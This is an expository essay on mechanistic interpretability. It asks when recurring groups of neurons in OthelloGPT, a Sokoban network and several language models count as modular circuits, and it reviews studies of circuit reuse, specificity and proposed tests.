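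Tied weights don't guarantee a correct general rule either. An expert Go player pointed out that Leela Zero sometimes fails to detect that a large group has only one liberty left, and suggested that it relies on layers of heuristics. This may be partly because good players rarely need the literal number of liberties. They care more about how many moves a capture would take in practice, which depends on the surrounding stones.

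### From tied to untied networks

These networks can't show whether training alone would produce the same detector on every square, because their designs guarantee it. But the designs don't tie weights across directions, so any copies of a detector for different directions must come from training. In this respect, the four directions in Sokoban resemble the squares in OthelloGPT.

Training produced detectors for all four directions, but in unequal numbers. The Sokoban network has three channels for pushing a box up, six for down, five for left and six for right. For the player's own moves, the numbers are three, two, one and four, in the same order. The channels' connections also differ in strength. In one level with two equally good routes, the network selected "down" over "right" because the "down" channel reinforces itself more strongly. Taufeeque and colleagues found plan extension kernels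 for all four directions in four more separately trained networks, so having detectors for every direction, but in unequal numbers, seems to be a stable result.

If OthelloGPT handles squares as the Sokoban network handles directions, a search for copies should find most families complete, with different numbers of backups and somewhat different weights. But squares are probably harder, because OthelloGPT would need detectors for 60 playable squares, each learning from only some of the boards. The Sokoban network has only four directions, and the channels for each learn from moves all over the grid.

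The chess network Maia-3 has location-bound features even though it can apply a general rule at every square without extra weights, so a missing copy in OthelloGPT isn't necessarily a failure to generalize. The low ratings for raw chess neurons also indicate that combinations of neurons might match across squares even when individual neurons don't.

Comparing a Sokoban network with OthelloGPT can't isolate the effect of tied weights, because the games, training methods and inputs all differ. A direct test would be to train two networks to find legal Othello moves from the board itself, one with tied weights and one without. Researchers could then check whether the untied network learns shifted versions of the tied network's units. They could also vary the number of neurons and training games, since the networks that learned addition twice had plenty of spare capacity.

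## When a recurring group counts as a modular circuit

Researchers use "modular" for different properties. Even if a search of OthelloGPT found a neuron like L5N1393 at all 32 squares where its three-square pattern can make a move legal, they could disagree about whether these neurons form a modular circuit. Nanda defines a modular circuit as one that starts or ends at an interpretable variable inside the network, so L5N1393 would qualify even without copies at other squares. Csordás and colleagues look for a set of weights that performs one function. Saha and colleagues use a standard from neuroscience, in which damaging one part should impair one function and spare another, and damaging a second part should do the reverse.

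### Five tests

Much of the disagreement comes down to which of five tests a group has to pass.

1. *Recurrence*: the group plays a part on many different inputs.
2. *Same function*: its members compute the same thing, allowing for the different places they read from and write to.
3. *Narrow interface*: it exchanges only a few signals with the rest of the network.
4. *Specificity*: removing it harms its own function and little else.
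5. *Sufficiency*: it still does its job when the parts around it are switched off.

A group can meet some of these criteria and fail others. The two adders that Csordás and colleagues found are each sufficient for one sum and fairly specific to it, but they may add in different ways. The neurons that appeared to flip discs in OthelloGPT responded to captures across thousands of games, but they were not sufficient to do the flipping.

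*Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (2025) offers a measure of how isolated a module *C* is:

I(C) = W_int / (W_int + W_ext).

W_int is the total absolute weight of the connections inside the module, and W_ext is the total for connections that cross its boundary. Measuring isolation with these weights suits modules that span several layers. If the 32 copies of L5N1393 were all in layer 5, they would have no connections to each other, so their isolation would be 0 however simple each one was. For such a family, it makes more sense to count the variables each member reads and writes. L5N1393 mainly reads three squares and promotes one move, but the probes don't account for 36% of its input weights, so it could read more variables than this.

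### Recurring without being specific

Suppose a few early neurons compute who owns D3. They contribute whenever a particular flanking pattern through D3 makes a move legal, so tracing the circuit for that pattern will find them every time. But an average square belongs to about 68 of the 960 flanking patterns that can make a move legal, so removing these neurons would also make the network worse at detecting dozens of other patterns. If accuracy fell by 40 percentage points for both the traced pattern and the others, the neurons would be necessary for the traced pattern but not specific to it.

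They would still be specific to the ownership of D3. The result depends on which function the researcher names, and the right name isn't always obvious. The move detector L0N260 marks A4 as no longer blank, but it also helps L1N421 register captures below A4. If its function is "mark A4 as filled", removing it should cause damage unrelated to that function. If its function is "signal that a player has just moved to A4", we would expect the same damage.

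Removing only one group of neurons and comparing the effects on two functions can also mislead. Removing the neurons for one line might spare another line only because the network has more backups for the second. Saha and colleagues therefore require a double dissociation, in which removing a second group harms the second function and spares the first. This test still assumes that the remaining parts work as before. *MinShap* (2026) warns that this assumption can fail when circuits are redundant or reorganise after a removal. Redundancy is a concern in OthelloGPT because it has many pattern neurons per square.

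### Shared components across tasks

One worry about circuit research is that if a model uses a different circuit for every task, a complete set of circuits would be no easier to understand than the model itself. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, addressed this worry by comparing two tasks in GPT-2 Medium, an early language model. In one, the model reads that Matthew and Robert were at a school and that Robert gave a ring to somebody, and has to name the recipient, Matthew. In the other, it reads about three coloured objects and has to name the colour of one.

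Of the 32 attention heads across the two circuits, 25 (78%) belong to both. In both tasks, some heads detect a repeated word and "mover heads" copy a candidate answer to the output. In the names task, three "inhibition heads" also steer the mover heads away from the wrong name. The same three heads are active in the colour task, but they spread their signal over all the colours, and the model is right only 49.6% of the time.

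If the heads work together as they do in the names task, pointing the inhibition heads at the two wrong colours should stop the mover heads from attending to those colours. Merullo and colleagues forced the three inhibition heads to attend to the wrong colours. They did the same with a fourth head, which directly lowers the score of whatever it attends to. Accuracy rose to 93.7%, and the mover heads attended less to the wrong colours.

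The researchers had to supply the wrong colours, so this was not a way to make the model better at the task. Changing the fourth head alone also raised accuracy to 78.1%, and that head would help regardless of what the mover heads did. Changing only the inhibition heads raised accuracy to 81.5%, which is more informative because most of their effect has to pass through other heads.

*Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) concludes from this work that reuse can occur, but that researchers should not assume its presence or absence in a new model or task. Its experiments found partial reuse between symbolic and natural-language versions of a task. Both versions require a yes-or-no answer, so the shared heads might weigh the evidence or only handle the answer.

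### Consistency and specificity in language models

Tasks that share components don't necessarily share an algorithm, because every task may need those components. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, tested this in five models with 2.6 to 4 billion parameters, from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families. Their six tasks were addition, Boolean logic, the names task, a multiple-choice question about colours, and an easy and a hard set of science questions.

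They used two methods, EAP-IG and RelP, to estimate how much each part of a model contributes to an answer. Both combine the change in a part's activation when the question changes with the sensitivity of the answer to that activation. For each of 1,000 examples per task, the top 10% of parts formed that example's circuit *C*ᵢ. The task circuit *S* consists of the parts that appear in at least half of these. Consistency is the average share of an example's circuit that the task circuit covers:

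reuse = average of |*S* ∩ *C*ᵢ| / |*C*ᵢ|.

To measure specificity, Li and Subramani removed circuits and recorded the fall in accuracy on 200 new examples:

specificity gap for task A = (fall on A without A's circuit) − (average fall on A without another task's circuit).

A gap of zero means a task depends no more on its own circuit than on other tasks' circuits. The paper also measured necessity, which is the drop in accuracy after removing the circuit minus the drop after removing a similar random set of parts, divided by the original accuracy.

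| Parts of the circuit | Method | Reuse (median) | Necessity (mean) | Specificity gap (mean) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention heads and whole MLP blocks | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.56 | 0.7 points |
| Attention heads and whole MLP blocks | RelP | 78.4% | 0.11 | 5.4 points |
| Individual MLP neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9% | 0.49 | 29.4 points |
| Individual MLP neurons | RelP | 4.5% | 0.50 | 26.8 points |

Circuits made of large parts recur within a task but are not very specific to it. The circuits EAP-IG found for two different tasks had an average overlap of 0.56, where 1 means identical. In one Llama model, 17 parts belonged to the circuits of all six tasks, so their recurrence doesn't explain how the model adds numbers or chooses names. Fourteen of them were MLP blocks and three were attention heads, one of which mostly attended to the marker at the start of the text.

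The size of the parts explains much of this result. With EAP-IG, the average example's circuit included at least 60% of the MLP blocks in every model, and all 28 for addition in the Llama models. Removing that many blocks would hurt performance on almost any task. Merullo and colleagues counted only attention heads, so the criticism applies less directly to their finding. They note that a known circuit for comparing numbers, in a smaller GPT-2 model, shares essentially no heads with the names circuit.

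Circuits made of neurons, by contrast, are fairly specific, but few neurons recur from one example to the next. This doesn't rule out reusable functions, because a perfect family of copies, with each neuron performing the same function at a different position, would give the same result. If the task were "find a legal move in Othello", the line detector L5N1393 would matter only on boards with its own line. No single line is likely to appear on half of all boards, so the task circuit would leave out nearly all the line detectors, even if they were exact copies. Finding such a family requires testing whether the pattern recurs at a different place, rather than whether the same neuron recurs.

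Li and Subramani repeated their analysis of the names task on one Gemma model, using features from sparse autoencoders. Removing the 256 features in the task circuit left accuracy at 100%, but removing each example's own most important features cut the probability of the right name by a factor of at least 160,000. They conclude that the common features encode the sentence template, while the features that select the name vary between examples. Those varying features could be copies that do the same job for different names, but the experiment doesn't test this.

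Neurons in larger models are also specific to certain areas of tasks. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, studied six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters on 46 tasks, which they divided into language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. They picked the 0.1% of neurons that mattered most for each task. The overlap between two tasks' neurons averaged 12.9% when the tasks were in the same area and 3.0% when they were in different areas. Disrupting one task's neurons reduced accuracy by 25.9% on other tasks in its area and by 2.5% on tasks in other areas. They ranked neurons once per task, so their results don't show whether the same neurons recur from example to example.

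Groups in a single model can differ in specificity. In *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models* (2025), removing features for facts about countries mostly left accuracy at or near 100%, while removing features for changing verb forms harmed every task.

### Grouping features by their role

Another approach is to look for parts that keep playing the same role. Cao, Do and Thai (2026) do this for sparse autoencoder features in *Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression*. They describe each feature by the contexts that activate it most, and measure the distance between two features as the least movement needed to turn one collection of contexts into the other.

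They then take many prompts that pose a similar problem, trace a circuit of 200 features for each, and use the distances to sort each circuit into 10 "supernodes". If features *u* and *v* appear in *n*ᵤ and *n*ᵥ circuits, and share a supernode in *n*ᵤᵥ of them, their similarity is

*n*ᵤᵥ / (*n*ᵤ + *n*ᵥ − *n*ᵤᵥ).

For example, two features that appear in eight and six circuits, and share a supernode in five, have a similarity of 5/9, or 0.56. Spectral clustering on these similarities produces "modular feature groups". For prompts that continue a numbered sequence, one group detects opening brackets. Another contains features that recognise the sequence, such as one that fires on "03" after "02" has appeared.

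These groups recur by construction, and the examples suggest that their members have related functions. But a handful of examples is the only evidence for the groups. The researchers did not remove any group to see what the model lost, so they tested neither specificity nor sufficiency.

The method would also need to change to find copies in OthelloGPT. It places features close together if they fire in similar contexts, but detectors for C3 and F6 fire on different boards. Comparing input-output signatures after shifting them so that their board positions line up would solve this, and the rest of the procedure could stay the same.

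### What one member can predict

The main argument for treating a recurring group as a module is that it leaves researchers with less to explain. If OthelloGPT's line detectors form complete families, researchers could explain 48 templates instead of 960 separate patterns. Giving many neurons the same name doesn't reduce the work in this way. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) defines understanding as the ability to use knowledge of a network's mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve other practical goals. By that standard, studying L5N1393 should let researchers predict what happens at a square they have not tested.

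However, any network that finds legal moves must respond to the same pattern one column to the right, whether or not it does so with a copy of L5N1393. The most informative predictions are therefore about things the rules of Othello don't determine, especially the network's mistakes.

L1N421 offers a good test. After a move to A4, it sometimes pushes B4 or C4 towards "yours" when the disc is "mine". Turning the board by 180 degrees moves A4 to the bottom row, and B4 and C4 to the two squares directly above it. No one appears to have checked whether a neuron there makes the corresponding mistake. If one does, the behaviour at A4 will have allowed us to predict an error that does not follow from the rules of the game.

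### Labels and mixed neurons

One objection is that the analyst may have imposed the order. Sharkey and colleagues distinguish between finding roles for a network's parts and looking for parts that fit roles chosen in advance. Much of the Othello work leans towards the second approach. For instance, the decision trees used by Singh and colleagues can describe a neuron only in terms of the 320 facts they receive, all of which concern particular squares. Some of the order in a family of neurons might therefore come from that list of facts.

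The choice of method matters too. In Li and Subramani's study, when the parts were attention heads and MLP blocks, the two methods' circuits for the same task overlapped by only 0.23, less than the overlap between EAP-IG's circuits for different tasks.

Labels can fail tests, as those of the flipping neurons did. The labels for legal-move detectors passed a test with matched controls, which is hard to explain if the analyst merely invented them. Researchers can also form groups before naming them. Han and colleagues let an algorithm group the 46 tasks by their shared neurons, and the result agreed well with the four areas (0.78 on an index where 1 is perfect agreement and chance gives about 0). But they had chosen the tasks with those areas in mind, so this evidence is only partly convincing.

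Superposition raises a different problem, because any group of neurons may contain pieces of several functions, so that removing it harms them all. Saha and colleagues reply that functions can be separate even when they share neurons. In the networks where removing directions separated two tasks but removing neurons did not, even a search for the best division of neurons scored only 0.08, so a better choice of neurons would not have separated the tasks.

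This defense of modularity changes what has to recur, so a search of OthelloGPT might have to compare groups of directions. Comparing single neurons could miss some families. Sparse features, an obvious choice of directions, did not solve the problem for Li and Subramani. In the Gemma model, features were about as specific as neurons, and their reuse was only 17.3%, compared with 9.4% for neurons.

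### Does the repetition only mirror the game?

The objection most specific to board games is that repetition in the network may only reflect repetition in the game. In Othello, the same rule applies all over the board, so separate neurons could learn similar detectors without sharing a mechanism, as they did in Ingrosso and Goldt's networks. *Neuronal Group Communication for Efficient Neural representation* (2025) suggests a related problem in language models, where many neurons in different layers may duplicate one another's functions because the architecture cannot merge them.

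The exact symmetries of Othello explain only a small part of the repetition in a complete family of patterns. L5N1393's pattern runs from C0 through D1 to E2, with columns numbered from 0. The symmetries link it to three other patterns, only one of which runs in the same direction, from A2 through B3 to C4. A complete family would have 32 members in that direction, and the other 30 would be where the boards have different statistics.

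The flanking rule repeats even where the game is not symmetrical, so a family of copies isn't evidence of a general function that the network applies to each square in turn. The family is still as useful to a researcher, who has one explanation to work out instead of 32.

The repetition could also come from the method, if labels based on the rules make any network look orderly. Han and colleagues had a similar concern because tasks in the same area use similar words. They ran their analysis on GPT-2, which represents the meanings of such words but did no better than chance on the reasoning tasks. GPT-2 showed the division between language and everything else, but not the divisions among the three kinds of reasoning. So the finer grouping seems to depend on being able to do the tasks, although GPT-2 also differs from the larger models in other ways.

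The equivalent check for Othello would be to run the whole search on an untrained copy of OthelloGPT and on a network trained on a game with the same board but no flanking rule. Families that also appeared in these networks would be products of the search.

Retraining could then distinguish separate copies of a detector from a shared unit. Researchers could briefly train OthelloGPT on a variant that forbids one kind of capture near a single corner. If the detectors are separate copies, those far from the corner should change little, whereas with a shared unit the change would also appear at other squares.

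### Which test is decisive

People who favour the modular reading tend to give most weight to *same function*, because one explanation can cover every recurrence only if the function stays the same. Merullo and colleagues support their case by using one task's circuit to predict what the heads will do in another task. Nanda gives most weight to the interface, because it lets researchers study one part without understanding the rest.

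Critics are more likely to insist on *specificity*. Li and Subramani argue that we learn little about any one task from a circuit that turns up for every task. But Saha and colleagues and Han and colleagues also use this test to argue that networks are modular. Lin and colleagues rely partly on the *same function* test to argue against a compact algorithm in OthelloGPT, reporting that L1N421's rule doesn't carry over to shifted positions.

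For reuse across squares, *same function* has to be established first, because without it there is no family to test. The test for specificity then depends on the kind of reuse. If the network has a separate copy for each square, removing one copy should harm its own square and spare the rest, as Kniazev and Fijalkow found when they removed Sudoku neurons one cell at a time. Removing a shared unit should instead harm the same function at every square it serves. Requiring damage at only one square would therefore rule out every shared unit, including convolutional filters.
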